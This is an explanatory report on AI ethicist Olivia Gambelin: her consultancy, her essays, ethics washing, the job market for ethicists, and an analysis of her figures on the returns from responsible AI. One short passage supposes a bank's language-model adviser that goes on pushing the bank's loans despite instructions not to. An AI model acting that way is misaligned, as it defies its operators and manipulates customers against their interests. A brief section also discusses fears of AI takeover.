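# Olivia Gambelin's essays and online writing on practical AI ethics

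## Who is Olivia Gambelin, and what has she published online?

Olivia Gambelin is an American AI ethicist, someone trained in ethical analysis who applies it to decisions about AI systems. In 2019 she co-founded Ethical Intelligence, a consultancy that sells such analysis to companies, and in 2024 she published *Responsible AI*, a book for managers. Her shorter writing has appeared in a journal, her firm's own magazine, the trade press and a newsletter. Nearly all of it is about how a business that says it cares about ethics can put ethics into practice.

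There were already plenty of AI ethics principles when Gambelin started. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) describe a proliferation of AI ethics codes and guidelines, which followed a growing sense that existing law did too little to protect people from AI's harms. Such codes name values like fairness or transparency but seldom tell a product team what to change. Gambelin's profession is practical AI ethics, the attempt to turn those values into changes to products.

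### Silicon Valley, Edinburgh, Brussels

Gambelin grew up outside San Francisco. In *Interview with Olivia Gambelin, CEO of Ethical Intelligence* (2023), published by 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, she said that technology companies there used the locals as guinea pigs. In All Tech is Human's *CHANGEMAKERS*, an interview from Ethical Intelligence's early years, she credited Silicon Valley for her technical literacy and ambition but complained of its "solutionism", the habit of trying to solve every human problem with another gadget.

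Gambelin earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and entrepreneurship in 2017, according to *Not 'Can we?,' but 'Should we?'*, a Baylor University alumni profile. She then took a master's at Edinburgh, which she has called a master's in AI ethics. It was formally an MSc in Philosophy with a concentration in AI ethics. A biography at citiesabc adds that she worked on probability and moral responsibility in autonomous cars.

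The company grew out of weekly pub meetings of the Beneficial AI Society, a student group Gambelin co-founded in 2018, where philosophers and programmers argued about recent AI applications. Businesses began to take an interest. She and a fellow student, Anna van Oosterzee, concluded that there was plenty of demand for advice on AI ethics and plenty of supply, "but there's nobody in the middle", as she told Kelly (2019), in *New Edinburgh Consultancy Looks to Shake Up AI Ethics*. In June 2019 they tried out their methods on three client projects, with students doing much of the work, and they set the official launch for late August. Later biographies name Gambelin alone as founder.

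She now splits her year between San Francisco, where she works among startups and investors, and Brussels, where she advises on AI policy and regulation. Jacob Ward (2025), in *Can AI Be Ethical?*, introduced her to his podcast audience as someone trying to persuade Silicon Valley that good ethics are good business, and European regulators that good business can be ethical. In the All Tech is Human interview, she said Europeans are more open to ethical principles for their own sake, while Americans want to know what ethics is worth, and that at the time nobody could show them a clear link to profit. This is only her general impression from having lived in both places.

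Shortly before her book came out, Gambelin told the investment firm William Blair that public bodies bring the public interest to AI rules but often lack experience of how companies build the technology. Her example was the EU's AI Act. Its first draft did not mention generative AI, so the drafters had to revise it after ChatGPT was released.

### Ethics as a Service

Ethical Intelligence had been in business for about two years before its business model had a name, "Ethics as a Service". In 2021 the firm devoted the first issue of its magazine, *The Equation*, to the term. The issue, titled *Ethics as a Service*, credits the term to Jessica Morley, the Oxford researcher who led the paper of the same name.

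Helena Ward explained the idea in that issue by comparing it to software as a service, in which a vendor provides a program over a network. Here the customer gets ethical assistance and advice at scale, through tools that adapt to each case. The customer should expect fewer harms from carelessly built products, as well as new ways to grow. But Ward insisted that the tools need a trained ethicist to operate them, just as a company consults a lawyer about compliance or an accountant about tax.

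The analogy with software is imperfect because software scales at almost no cost per copy, while more ethics work takes more of an ethicist's time. Ethical Intelligence addressed this by building a network of outside specialists rather than a large staff. It started with a team of 15 experts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy*. By November 2022, Gambelin counted 79 in the network, mostly academics and independent consultants. Her biographies now describe it as the world's largest network of responsible AI practitioners, without giving a number.

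The work for clients was at first bespoke, consisting of risk analyses, protocols and project proposals. For a childhood obesity project involving the Scottish Government and Unicef, the founders wrote a charter on the ethical use of data. They also advised the investment firm Franklin Templeton on how it partners with other companies, and began work with the University of Edinburgh on technology to support students at risk of mental health difficulties.

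By 2022 Gambelin's firm had something closer to a product, the EI Ethics Board, which she described to 4TU.Ethics as an online platform through which a company consults a standing panel of three experts. The firm first looked at the client's technology, industry and country, then usually chose one person with a management background, one from the hard sciences or technology, and one who knew the client's industry. The panel stayed the same so that people would trust it enough to speak openly, but the client could still call on the rest of the network when a new problem came up. Gambelin also required the client's leaders to meet the board monthly or quarterly.

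The firm interviewed applicants to the network twice. The first interview checked that they had the skills they claimed. The second tested how they solved problems and looked for curiosity and a nonjudgmental attitude because, she said, clients are afraid of the subject they have come to discuss. The experts then used a common method based on regulation, industry practice in areas such as change management, and value sensitive design, an academic approach in which designers consider human values from the start.

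Morley's co-authors at Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, had run a lighter version in their accelerator for AI startups. They had held more than 80 structured one-hour meetings, each between a startup and two ethics advisers. Gambelin's board was a continuing relationship, and presumably a much larger commitment for the client.

After its first large clients, the firm turned to startups and small and medium-sized companies. According to Gambelin's later biographies, she has advised companies ranging from newly funded startups to the Fortune 500, in health care, finance and media. She told William Blair that companies in high-risk industries ask what they have missed, whether they comply with the law and what new rules are coming, while those in creative or lightly regulated fields want to know whether privacy or fairness could set them apart from competitors.

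She has described two slightly different gaps in the market. In 2019 she said that the experts and the interested companies existed, but somebody had to introduce them. Looking back in 2022, she described a lack of know-how, with much talk of ethics but no clear direction on how to design with it in mind or prevent harm. A network of experts fills the first gap, but the second requires methods that work, which are harder to supply and much harder to check from outside.

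Her clients are also self-selected. In 2022 she said that the market was so young that the companies coming to her already wanted ethics, and she told William Blair that she does not try to reach founders with a different mindset. This is a sensible way to run a small consultancy, but it means that the good results she reports from practice come mostly from firms that were already willing.

### AI ethics and responsible AI

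Gambelin distinguishes AI ethics from responsible AI, though many people treat the terms as one. She defines AI ethics generally as the practice of putting human values into technology, a definition she says any ethicist would accept. Her own version is narrower. She told William Blair that it is "a very design-based approach", in which she looks at the technology itself and asks whether a given value needs protecting or whether the product should be built to advance it. She describes responsible AI as "the big umbrella" over AI ethics, regulation, governance and safety, and it concerns how an organisation develops and runs its systems.

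A company building a tool that ranks job applicants has to decide whether the tool should see an applicant's age and what it should show rejected candidates. By her definition, these are questions of AI ethics because the answers change the product. Who has to approve the tool before launch and who is told when the rankings go wrong are questions of responsible AI. A company might do well at one and badly at the other, with a thoughtful design team but no complaints procedure, or an impressive committee that never changes a feature.

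It is unclear how standard the distinction is. In the interview, she first presented it as the way she likes to define the terms. When the interviewer asked, she called it commonly accepted and claimed only her framework for implementing responsible AI as her own. She has also not always kept to it. In the Baylor profile, she said that her firm stood for responsible AI, by which she meant asking "Should we?" and not only "Can we?" "Should we?" is surely an ethical question before it is an operational one. In 2022 she spoke of blueprints for "ethical AI" that dealt with people, management and governance, which she later placed under responsible AI. The distinction is best taken as her settled usage from about the time of the book.

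Gambelin describes ethics as a grey space. When people reach a firm answer to a question in that space, the answer can become regulation. She therefore sees compliance as the minimum, with ethics beginning above it. She said much the same in 2022, when regulation was the base layer of her firm's method. The founders were more ambitious in 2019, when they wanted to "turn the grey of tech ethics into black and white" for businesses. By 2024 Gambelin was telling investors that she has no black-and-white answers and that companies need people who can work without them. This promise is more modest and more believable, but it gives clients less to hold a consultant to.

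### Her writing in order of date

Searches turned up no Medium post of hers that would open, so this account rests on her writing elsewhere.

*Brave* (Gambelin, 2020), the earliest piece, is an academic paper that offers a preliminary definition of the AI ethicist's job. It appeared in *AI and Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal whose founding editorial board includes Gambelin.

Gambelin wrote "Unlocking Innovation Through Ethics" for business readers in the 2021 issue of *The Equation*. She argues that people who complain that ethics gets in the way of innovation misunderstand innovation, which she defines as introducing something new that benefits the company, regardless of speed. In her view, successful innovations begin with a problem that somebody needs solved, but much of the technology industry has run short of such problems and adds features instead. Ethics helps to find new ones because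 it involves asking what people value and where they are not getting it, such as control over their own data or fair treatment by an algorithm.

The second half of the essay is about risk. She writes that failing fast is fine until the failure damages a user's well-being. A company that keeps exceeding that limit builds up "ethical debt", a phrase modelled on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. If the company knows the limit beforehand, it can take commercial risks with more confidence.

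A few pages later in the same issue, Anat Elhalal, who had been head of AI technology at Digital Catapult, was less optimistic. She said that responsible innovation slows product development and normally adds friction. She believed that the long-term benefits outweigh the costs, but thought most companies would need more data before they spent money on it. Gambelin's essay does not really answer this concern. She shows that a slower company may still be innovative by taking speed out of the definition of innovation, but she does not show that the company can afford to be slower. Her evidence that thoughtful companies are pulling ahead is her own observation, and she names none of them.

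In 2022, Gambelin co-wrote the Ethics Maturity Continuum, a self-assessment for AI startups. In *The Ethics Maturity Continuum*, the venture capital firm BGV recommends it to entrepreneurs as a way to find their strengths and weaknesses. In 2024, she wrote her only article for Built In, a technology trade site, on whether organisations are ready to take a stance on responsible AI. Built In's author page, *Olivia Gambelin*, lists her expertise as responsible AI and business strategy. Her book *Responsible AI* came out the same year from Kogan Page, a business publisher.

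Since then her main outlet has been *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, a free Substack newsletter whose stated audience is the next generation of AI leaders, entrepreneurs and innovators. Gambelin published twelve posts there between 21 August 2024 and 20 May 2025. Four are interviews she conducted, and two present use cases for the Values Canvas, her planning template for responsible AI. The other six are essays. Those from 2024 tended to be about imagination and the limits of technology. One draws on a children's book, another on a Vietnamese farmer, and a third offers an alternative to the fear of an AI overlord.

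The 2025 posts are more practical. The January post covers where AI innovation shows promise of growth. In February she interviewed Iliana Grosse-Buening about the practical side of well-being in AI, and in March she interviewed Philipp Adamidis and Antoine Gautier about how to test for trust. The May post is about teaching and how language models might deepen education instead of hindering it.

The newsletter directory Reletter lists four later issues of *In Pursuit of Good Tech*. Three cover how AI standards are made, learning to "speak techie", and finding purpose in a workplace that uses AI. The fourth, "I Wonder if Waymos Wave", starts from driverless taxis. The directory lists Karin Golde as a second author and does not attribute the four issues to either writer, so they may not all represent Gambelin's views.

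Her job title has changed along with the outlets she publishes in. The European Commission's speaker biography, *Olivia Gambelin*, still introduced her as an AI ethicist in 2023. *Meet Olivia*, the biography on her own site, describes her as an AI strategist. On her newsletter's services page, she tells prospective clients that most organisations have "a clarity problem" rather than an AI problem, because they bought the technology and lost sight of why. A few lines later, she gives ethics as the reason her advice is good for business.

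## What does she think an ethicist should do in a company, and can one prevent ethics washing?

Before Gambelin called herself a strategist, she tried to define the role of AI ethicist. The title was new in 2020, and it was unclear what the job involved or what skills it needed. In "Brave: what it means to be an AI Ethicist", published that October, she asks what an ethicist is in the context of AI and what working in industry adds to the role. She concludes that bravery is the characteristic that underlies all of it.

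### The argument of "Brave"

According to Connor Wright's 2021 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gambelin first distinguishes the ethicist from the field of AI ethics. The field also includes technologists, data scientists, lawyers and the public, because people with different backgrounds notice different risks. A lawyer might catch a tricky definition in a system's description. With self-driving cars, an ethicist can comment on the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. But engineers have to turn any answer into code, and members of the public, especially older people, can explain what they would need the cars for.

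The ethicist's own contribution is to reason from moral principles to a judgement about right and wrong in an AI context, then apply that judgement to a concrete case. In industry, the ethicist also has to stay objective when colleagues are upset, and often ends up saying who is responsible for an ethical fault. This requires a good knowledge of how the company designs, develops and deploys the system, but not of every ethical theory.

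An ethicist also needs some understanding of why people make bad decisions. The example is IBM, which released facial recognition technology despite its problems with bias. Finding out whether the developers lacked information about bias or were under internal pressure to launch is more useful than the unproductive question of why anyone would release a harmful product. The purpose is to explain the decision, not to excuse it.

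The ethicist needs bravery because they may be the only person in the room who objects to a profitable product. Others may be "silenced by a profit margin", in Wright's summary, and may make the ethicist a scapegoat if the product does not launch. The ethicist might have to object even when the company is obeying the law. For example, a company might keep a system's raw data private in a country where the law requires it and expose the data in another where the law does not.

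This explains convincingly why the job is frightening, but it is less clear why bravery should be more fundamental than the other traits. In *You Got To Have A Strong Backbone To Be In This Career*, an undated interview in Analytics India Magazine, Gambelin said that she put bravery in the paper because it often came up when she talked to fellow AI ethicists. She ranked it first because even a beautiful protocol and a comprehensive charter are wasted if the ethicist who designed them is too afraid to speak. But they are also wasted if her analysis is wrong, or if nobody has to listen to her.

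### Trained analysis and personal conscience

In the same interview, Gambelin explained why a company needs an ethicist when its staff already have consciences. She said people assume they can make ethical decisions in business because they make them every day. She agreed that they can, but said the scale is different because AI will replicate the decision many times. She described ethics as "very formulaic", a discipline with its own experts, and said an ethicist has to set aside her personal ethical framework to do the job.

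She would also prefer that the ethicist not write code, because a programmer gets caught up in how the system works, while the ethicist is there to ask why the company is building it. The ethicist still needs enough technical knowledge to ask good questions, which differ between supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns without them. The ethicist also needs empathy. Gambelin joked that she is part therapist, because she starts most meetings by telling people they are not bad people. Otherwise they become defensive and stop listening.

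The argument from scale shows that the decisions matter more, but not that a trained ethicist makes them better. Gambelin supports the second claim mainly by comparison with medicine, where ethicists have clear roles. "Formulaic" also fits badly with her later view of ethics as a grey space. Perhaps she means that the procedure is regular even when the answers are not. That would be reasonable, and it would make running a good process the ethicist's main skill.

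### What counts as ethics washing

The Carnegie Council defines ethics washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. This definition depends on intention, which outsiders can rarely observe. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, April 2025), Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade prefer a definition based on behaviour, under which an organisation is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act in ways that sufficiently match the signal. This excludes companies that behave badly without advertising their ethics, but it can include companies full of sincere people.

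Biddle and colleagues' main example is the external advisory council on AI that Google announced on 26 March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. Its unpaid volunteers were to meet four times a year, and Google's research and development teams would have been free to ignore their recommendations. Even if the members had thought carefully and given excellent advice, Biddle and colleagues would still call the council "merely symbolic", meaning that it advertised ethics without being able to promote it inside the company.

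Gambelin's direct remarks on ethics washing come from a 2022 interview with 4TU.Ethics, not an essay. Asked whether any client had misused her firm's ethics board, she said that her clients, who already wanted ethics, were not using it as "a PR stunt". But she recognised the risk. The firm required regular meetings with the client's leaders, monitored its clients closely, and had the board design protocols and frameworks that it could check afterwards. She said that these checks "ensure that there's no ethics washing".

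"Ensure" is a strong word, and she gave no example of a client that had failed a check. Her point about what clients want only answers the charge that they have bad intentions. Under the behavioural definition, a client that sincerely wants ethics can still be ethics washing if it launches a product its advisers warned about.

### Courage and power

In Wright's reading, Gambelin offers bravery as one of the qualities that keep the ethicist's position from becoming a marketing stunt. Biddle and colleagues look for the safeguard in the structure of the organisation instead. They understand power as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do, and they take their test for it from strategic contingency theory, which Hickson and colleagues developed in 1971 to explain why some departments have more influence than others. An ethics office has power if it meets all of these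 conditions to at least some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty for the organisation. Nobody knows exactly how users, regulators and communities will respond to a new AI system, and the office copes with this if it influences decisions about development and release.
- It is hard to replace, because the same expertise is not easily available elsewhere in the organisation or from contractors.
- It is central. Its work connects with the work of other units, and the organisation's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

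The last condition is awkward for anyone whose job includes saying no, since a company that dismissed its ethicist would probably launch its products sooner. Her absence would hurt the company only if other people penalized it. Biddle and colleagues suggest that this pressure could come from customers, campaigners, governments, or people the company depends on, such as major investors and hard-to-replace staff. They admit that it is difficult to sustain, especially in a private firm.

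Courage still matters in this account. An ethicist with the right to block a project may be too frightened to use it, and Biddle and colleagues tell investigators to ask both whether an office can refuse approval and whether it ever has. An ethicist without that right may persuade someone who has it to use it. Biddle and colleagues even concede that an office with no power could do some good, for example if its posters about social responsibility led a researcher to consider something new.

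But an ethicist's courage cannot make a company listen, and she may lose her job for it. *AI ethicists dirty hands problem* (2022) describes the case of Timnit Gebru, who bravely tried to change Google from the inside. Google seems to have forced her out after she wrote an article on the dangers of large language models.

Gambelin is aware of the problem. She told Analytics India Magazine that the technology industry had yet to settle where an ethicist's decision-making power lies, whether leaders support the role and where in the team it belongs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes the mandate and authority of company ethics teams as precarious, and says that regulation which relies on internal compliance will depend on these people's ability to wield power. Wright suggests spreading several ethicists through the company. That would make the job less lonely and probably catch problems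 sooner, but it would not help much if managers could still ignore them.

Even a brave ethicist faces another limit in Gambelin's account. Her example of a "hard no" is telling a boardroom that a system may bring short-term profit but will destroy the company in the long term. This argument is about the company's interests, so it should work well when the victims are customers who can leave, and much less well when they are people who will never learn that an algorithm rejected them.

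### An employee and a consultant

Suppose the company with the tool for ranking job applicants employs one ethicist, who reviews each version and sends comments to the product manager. The criteria apply to offices, but she can count as an office of one. She may be hard to replace if nobody else understands both ethics and the ranking model. But if the manager can launch the tool without reading her comments, she isn't influencing the decision and the company's work doesn't depend on her. She therefore has no power in this sense, even if her comments are bold.

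Now suppose that no version can launch without her signature, and that a law or a large customer makes the company keep this rule. She meets all the conditions without being any braver than before. But her company could still be ethics washing. Biddle and colleagues describe offices that have real power but too few staff to cover the company's projects, offices that waive the review when a deadline is close, and offices that managers have co-opted to cover up misconduct.

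The same company could instead hire a three-person panel from Gambelin's EI Ethics Board. The panel would have broader knowledge than one employee, and its regular meetings with the company's leaders would give it access that a junior ethicist may never get. But the panel would also be easier to replace, since the client could end the contract. Biddle and colleagues count contractors as substitutes, so a large network of ethicists for hire slightly weakens the position of every ethicist on a company's staff.

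The contract would determine whether the panel is central. The panel improves on Google's council because it works on open projects through a shared platform and writes protocols for the client to use. But Gambelin did not mention any right to stop a launch. Without that right, or a commitment by the client's leaders to follow its advice, the panel would probably fail a strict version of the test. It could still be very useful to a client that wants to listen.

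### Paying for ethics advice

An ethicist paid by the company under review has a reason to go easy on it, because an employee needs the salary and a consultant needs the client to renew. The problem also occurs outside business. Burema (2025), in *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, lists conflict of interest and ambiguous objectives among the difficulties of holding the job at an academic institution.

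Gambelin's firm has this conflict in two forms. Its income comes from the companies its experts advise, and it also judges whether those companies are ethics washing. If it decided that one of them was, it would have to confront or lose a customer and admit that the customer had been benefiting from its name. The firm looks for bravery when it interviews experts for its network, which may help in a difficult meeting, but it still depends on those companies for its income.

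The best reply is that refusing the money has drawbacks too. An outsider without a contract rarely sees a product before launch, when it is still easy to change. Independence is also hard to find elsewhere. Gebru later founded an independent research institute and has called for AI ethics to separate from Big Tech, but *AI ethicists dirty hands problem* points out that independent institutes and universities often take technology companies' money as well. Gambelin's firm has compared ethicists to lawyers and accountants, whose clients pay them without everyone dismissing their advice as worthless.

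This is a good reason to let ethicists take the work, but not to trust their results unchecked. Unlike lawyers and accountants, who can lose their licences, AI ethicists generally don't have one. The profession is becoming more formal. BSI's standard *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes the role requires, including an understanding of European values and fundamental rights. But a competent ethicist can still have a conflict of interest.

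Biddle and colleagues want investigators to ask some more relevant questions, including who can dismiss the ethicists, who sees their findings, and whether current and former staff may criticise the company in public. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer such questions in good faith, and that refusing is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof. It seems fair to hold ethics consultancies to the same rule, and Gambelin's could answer much of this without naming a client.

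Suspicion of paid ethicists can also go too far. Elettra Bietti (2021) warns against "ethics bashing", her term for trivialising ethics and moral philosophy by reducing them to things like ethics boards and corporate self-governance schemes. Someone who concludes from the collapse of Google's council that ethics is just public relations has accepted a corporate idea of what ethics is. Whether a ranking tool treats older applicants fairly is a real question even when the company pays the person asking it.

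*AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* criticises the ethicist's role without dismissing ethics. It questions the assumption that people with the job title "ethicist" should carry the burden of telling everyone else what to do, and it treats ethics washing as a political problem. This is a more serious challenge to "Brave" than the charge that ethicists can be bought, because it would apply even to a brave, skilled and honest ethicist.

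### The job market

The job that Gambelin defined has become harder to get, at least under that title. In July 2025, The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* reported that Lisa Talia Moretti, a UK-based academic who had worked as an AI ethicist for conglomerates and medium-sized businesses, had found in October 2024 that jobs in her field had dropped sharply. The Hustle's *There's no time for ethics in the AI arms race*, which summarises a report in the magazine Inc., says many others in the field have the same complaint, four years after the World Economic Forum stressed the profession's importance.

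Donig's figures in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* support these anecdotes. She found that roles focused on ethical technology fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical work on compliance and regulatory requirements grew to 66%. Her ethics category is broad, including algorithmic auditors and diversity specialists, and the figures are shares rather than numbers of jobs. But the whole field would have had to grow about sevenfold to keep the same number of ethics roles, and Donig describes the field as having largely evaporated. She adds that the remaining ethics positions are increasingly temporary advisory contracts, which let a company point to its ethicists without letting them challenge its decisions.

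Higher Ed Dive gave a much more encouraging figure in April 2026, in an article on the growth of university courses in AI ethics. It reported that employers post more than 100,000 jobs a year for people with expertise in the subject. The number matches the one in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), which analysed almost 4.5 million American postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. The paper counted any of these postings that asked for a skill relevant to ethics or governance, such as privacy law or fairness. Most of the jobs counted would not have "ethics" in the title, and the data end before the slump that Moretti described.

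The two sets of figures are compatible. Wiese and colleagues found that the share of AI postings asking for such skills rose from around 6% to around 10% in five years, with computer scientists, data scientists and financial specialists among the most affected. Employers may want more ethics from their technical staff and fewer ethicists. That would fit Gambelin's view that AI ethics is not only for the AI ethicist, but not her case for a trained specialist who keeps some distance from the code. It may also leave the problem of power unsolved. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports research in which engineers understood the risks but workplace culture prevented them from acting.

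Demand for ethicists persists in some places. The British government has a defined role for them, described in Government Digital and Data's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, which was updated in August 2026. AI laboratories have begun to recruit philosophers, according to Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, a 2026 note on an article in The Economist. It gives the example of philosophers who train models in Socratic questioning to make them less sycophantic, which is very different work from telling a company's leaders not to launch a product.

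Higher Ed Dive describes AI ethicists who make sure that their employer's use of AI complies with the law and the company's own code of conduct, often by auditing its tools. Gambelin would call legal compliance only the minimum. An auditor probably has a more secure place in a company than the ethicist in "Brave", since regulators and customers may ask to see the audit, but has less opportunity to ask why the company is building the product.

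## How does she think human values should enter a product, and does it pay?

Gambelin believes that asking why a company is building a product can make the product better as well as safer. She distinguishes two uses of ethics. A team can protect a value by finding and preventing the ways a product might damage it, or align with the value by designing the product to give users more of it. She associates protection with risk and alignment with innovation.

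Her 2021 essay in *The Equation*, Ethical Intelligence's magazine, already described both ideas, though not by these names, as a search for unmet needs and a limit on failure. She dismissed pizza delivery robots as a "wow factor" that would never solve a human need. She wanted companies to focus instead on needs such as well-being, care for the planet and connection with other people.

### Two ways to design a banking app

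Gambelin's clearest example comes from a 2025 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*. A bank wants its app to respect human agency, people's control over their own lives. Its team can protect agency by restricting where the app sends customers' data and how it shares it. The team can also align with agency, starting from the customer who wants to take control of their finances. It might then build a system of nudges that customers control and can consult almost like a financial adviser, with the data locked inside their own system.

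Privacy would work in much the same way. The bank would protect it by collecting only the data it needs and keeping transaction histories away from advertisers. It would align with privacy by looking for occasions when customers have to reveal more than they want to. Someone renting a flat, for example, may have to send the landlord months of bank statements. The app could instead issue a certificate confirming only that the tenant earns enough. A review of the app's privacy risks would probably never have led to this feature, because the bank doesn't cause the landlord's demand.

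The two uses can also conflict. The nudging system has to study a customer's spending closely, while a team concerned only with protection might prefer not to use that data. A bank with loans to sell also has a reason to nudge customers against their own interests. Gambelin told Pondering AI that companies don't have to choose between managing risk and innovating, or even balance the two, because work on risk frees them to innovate. She usually sees companies start with risk, which she compared to plugging the holes in a leaking water tank before filling it. That order seems sensible, but each new feature can create new risks.

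Both uses depend on knowing what the value means. Gambelin's example of a bad definition of privacy is "we don't steal your data", which she thinks covers perhaps 5% of the cases a company will meet. She wants a "living" definition, which the company revises when a case exposes a gap. She also recommends a root definition for the whole company, with more specific versions for each business unit and product. The bank's root definition might be that customers decide who learns about their finances. The app team would then have to work out what this means for two people who share an account.

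### Value alignment and AI takeover

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, but Gambelin means something else. Podcast host Kimberly Nevala suggested that Gambelin sees ethics as people using their values to direct technology, rather than putting values into the technology itself, and Gambelin agreed. She said that nine times out of ten, the challenges with AI come from the people and processes behind a product, and very rarely from its model architecture.

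She used curiosity as an example. A recommendation system that suggests random subjects seems curious, but a curious person also needs confidence, an appetite for risk and the ability to function in uncertainty. She would rather ask what kind of AI system would help its user be curious. She said she was researching this for her next book and did not have the answers yet.

"Nine times out of ten" is an impression from her work, and it allows for failures that good intentions don't prevent. Suppose everyone at the bank agrees that the app's adviser must never push the bank's own loans, and the team instructs the language model not to. The model might still push them in long conversations. Gambelin's approach helps the bank decide how the adviser should behave, but it doesn't ensure that the model behaves that way.

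Gambelin has said little in her interviews about some people's fear that a much more capable AI system with the wrong goals could take control from humans. In the subtitle of her newsletter post of 3 October 2024, "A Curious Case of AI", she promises an alternative to the fear of "an AI overlord takeover". On the podcast a few months later, she called the contest between humans and AI a false dichotomy. She said humans will always lose at finding patterns in huge data sets, but that this is a very narrow idea of intelligence. She is more interested in strengthening what she considers uniquely human, such as emotional intelligence and the ability to read body language.

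This may reassure people who feel that AI is making them obsolete, but it doesn't address the fear of a takeover, because a system could be dangerous without resembling a human. When William Blair's interviewer asked whether AI that makes big decisions outside human control would require global coordination, Gambelin said there was a strong need for it. She mentioned "existential, major risks", then turned to how differently cultures use technology.

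People who work on AI ethics and people who work on AI safety do not always get on. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had gone to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had thought the two terms were more or less synonyms until he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Gambelin doesn't share this hostility and counts safety as part of responsible AI, but she doesn't work on AI takeover.

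### Her business case in figures

Gambelin made her most detailed financial argument in her June 2024 Built In article, *1 Reason Why You Shouldn't Invest in Responsible AI* (Gambelin, 2024), an edited extract from her book. She begins with the reason not to invest, which is that an organisation needs around three years to see any business impact from responsible AI, so a company that wants quick results may do better to spend its money elsewhere.

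She compares the three years with AI investments in general, which take 1.2 to 1.6 years to reach a return but return only 1.3% on average. She asks readers to imagine what that return could be if AI failed 28% less often, the average reduction she gives for organisations with responsible AI practices. She expects the three years to shorten as the field matures. She adds that 52% of AI-driven companies had begun investing in responsible AI by 2023, so a company that waits will be far behind more than half of the industry by 2026.

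The return and the payback period come from ESI ThoughtLab's *Driving ROI Through AI* (2020), a telephone survey of executives at 1,200 companies in March and April 2020. The average return was 4.3% among the companies most advanced in AI and 0.2% among beginners. The average payback period was about 17 months. *Overperformers set the right foundation for their AI initiatives*, which Jarvis wrote for Deloitte, one of the survey's sponsors, gives averages of 1.2 years for leaders and 1.6 for beginners. These two averages are the ends of Gambelin's range. ESI ThoughtLab called its return figures "directional, not definitive". Among companies with negative or no returns, 79% had no system for measuring returns.

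The other figures match a spring 2022 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which had 1,093 respondents from 96 countries, at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'* says companies took three years on average to begin seeing business benefits. But Steven Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer and a co-author of the report, told VentureBeat that they took three years on average "to fully mature responsible AI". These two milestones could be years apart, and neither is payback, when a project has earned back its cost, so Gambelin's comparison with 1.2 to 1.6 years is loose. She also changes "around three years" to "up to three years", which presents an average as a maximum.

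The 52% were respondents who said their firms had at least some responsible AI practices. Not all of them worked at AI-driven companies, and 79% of them said their firms' efforts were limited in scale and scope. Only about 11% of all respondents were at firms with broader efforts. A company that started late would therefore have had less catching up to do than Gambelin suggests.

The 28% figure needs the most care. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, by Mills, Singer and colleagues, has the closest published figure, "nearly 30% fewer AI failures" at companies that put scaling responsible AI ahead of scaling AI. Gambelin's number is presumably the same result before rounding, but she applies it to all organisations with responsible AI practices, most of which have much weaker programmes. The failures ranged from technical glitches to biased decisions and problems with privacy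 or safety, and did not include commercial failures, such as a chatbot that works but attracts no customers.

More recent surveys support her argument in one respect. Deloitte's *AI ROI* draws on a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East. Most said that a typical AI use took two to four years to give a satisfactory return, and only 6% reported payback within a year. If AI in general is this slow, a three-year wait is no special reason to avoid responsible AI. In PwC (2025), nearly 60% of executives said that responsible AI improves returns and efficiency. This is encouraging, but the survey recorded executives' opinions and did not measure returns.

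### An illustrative calculation

Gambelin leaves readers to imagine the improved return, but a rough version is easy to calculate. Suppose that every project costs the same, that failed projects lose all their money and that successful ones all earn equally. Suppose also that 28% is a relative cut, so a failure rate of 50% falls to 36%. If the original failure rate is *f*, the share of successful projects rises from 1 − *f* to 1 − 0.72*f*. Each dollar spent on AI used to bring back $1.013. It now brings back

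1.013 × (1 − 0.72*f*) ÷ (1 − *f*).

The results in the table exclude the cost of the ethics work. The last column shows how much ethics spending would bring the return back down to 1.3%.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | New average return | Ethics spending that cancels the gain, per dollar spent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | about 8% | $0.07 |
| 40% | 28.8% | about 20% | $0.19 |
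| 50% | 36% | about 30% | $0.28 |
| 86% | 61.9% | about 176% | $1.72 |

The 40% row uses the share of projects with negative or no returns in ESI ThoughtLab's survey. The last row uses 86%, the low end of the 86 to 93% failure rate for AI that Gambelin gave William Blair without naming a source. A return of 176% is hard to believe when even the most advanced companies in the 2020 survey averaged 4.3%.

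The result also depends heavily on how much a failed project loses. A project with "no return" may have only broken even. If all the failures in the 40% row broke even, cutting them by 28% would raise the average return only from 1.3% to about 1.5%.

The calculation also assumes that unprofitable projects are failures of the kind BCG counted. If only a quarter of the losing projects in the 40% row were failures of that kind, and the rest were bad investments, the return would rise to about 6% instead of 20%. The direction of Gambelin's inference is therefore plausible, but a company can't tell from her figures whether the gain would cover an ethicist's fee.

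### Does the ethics work cause the gain?

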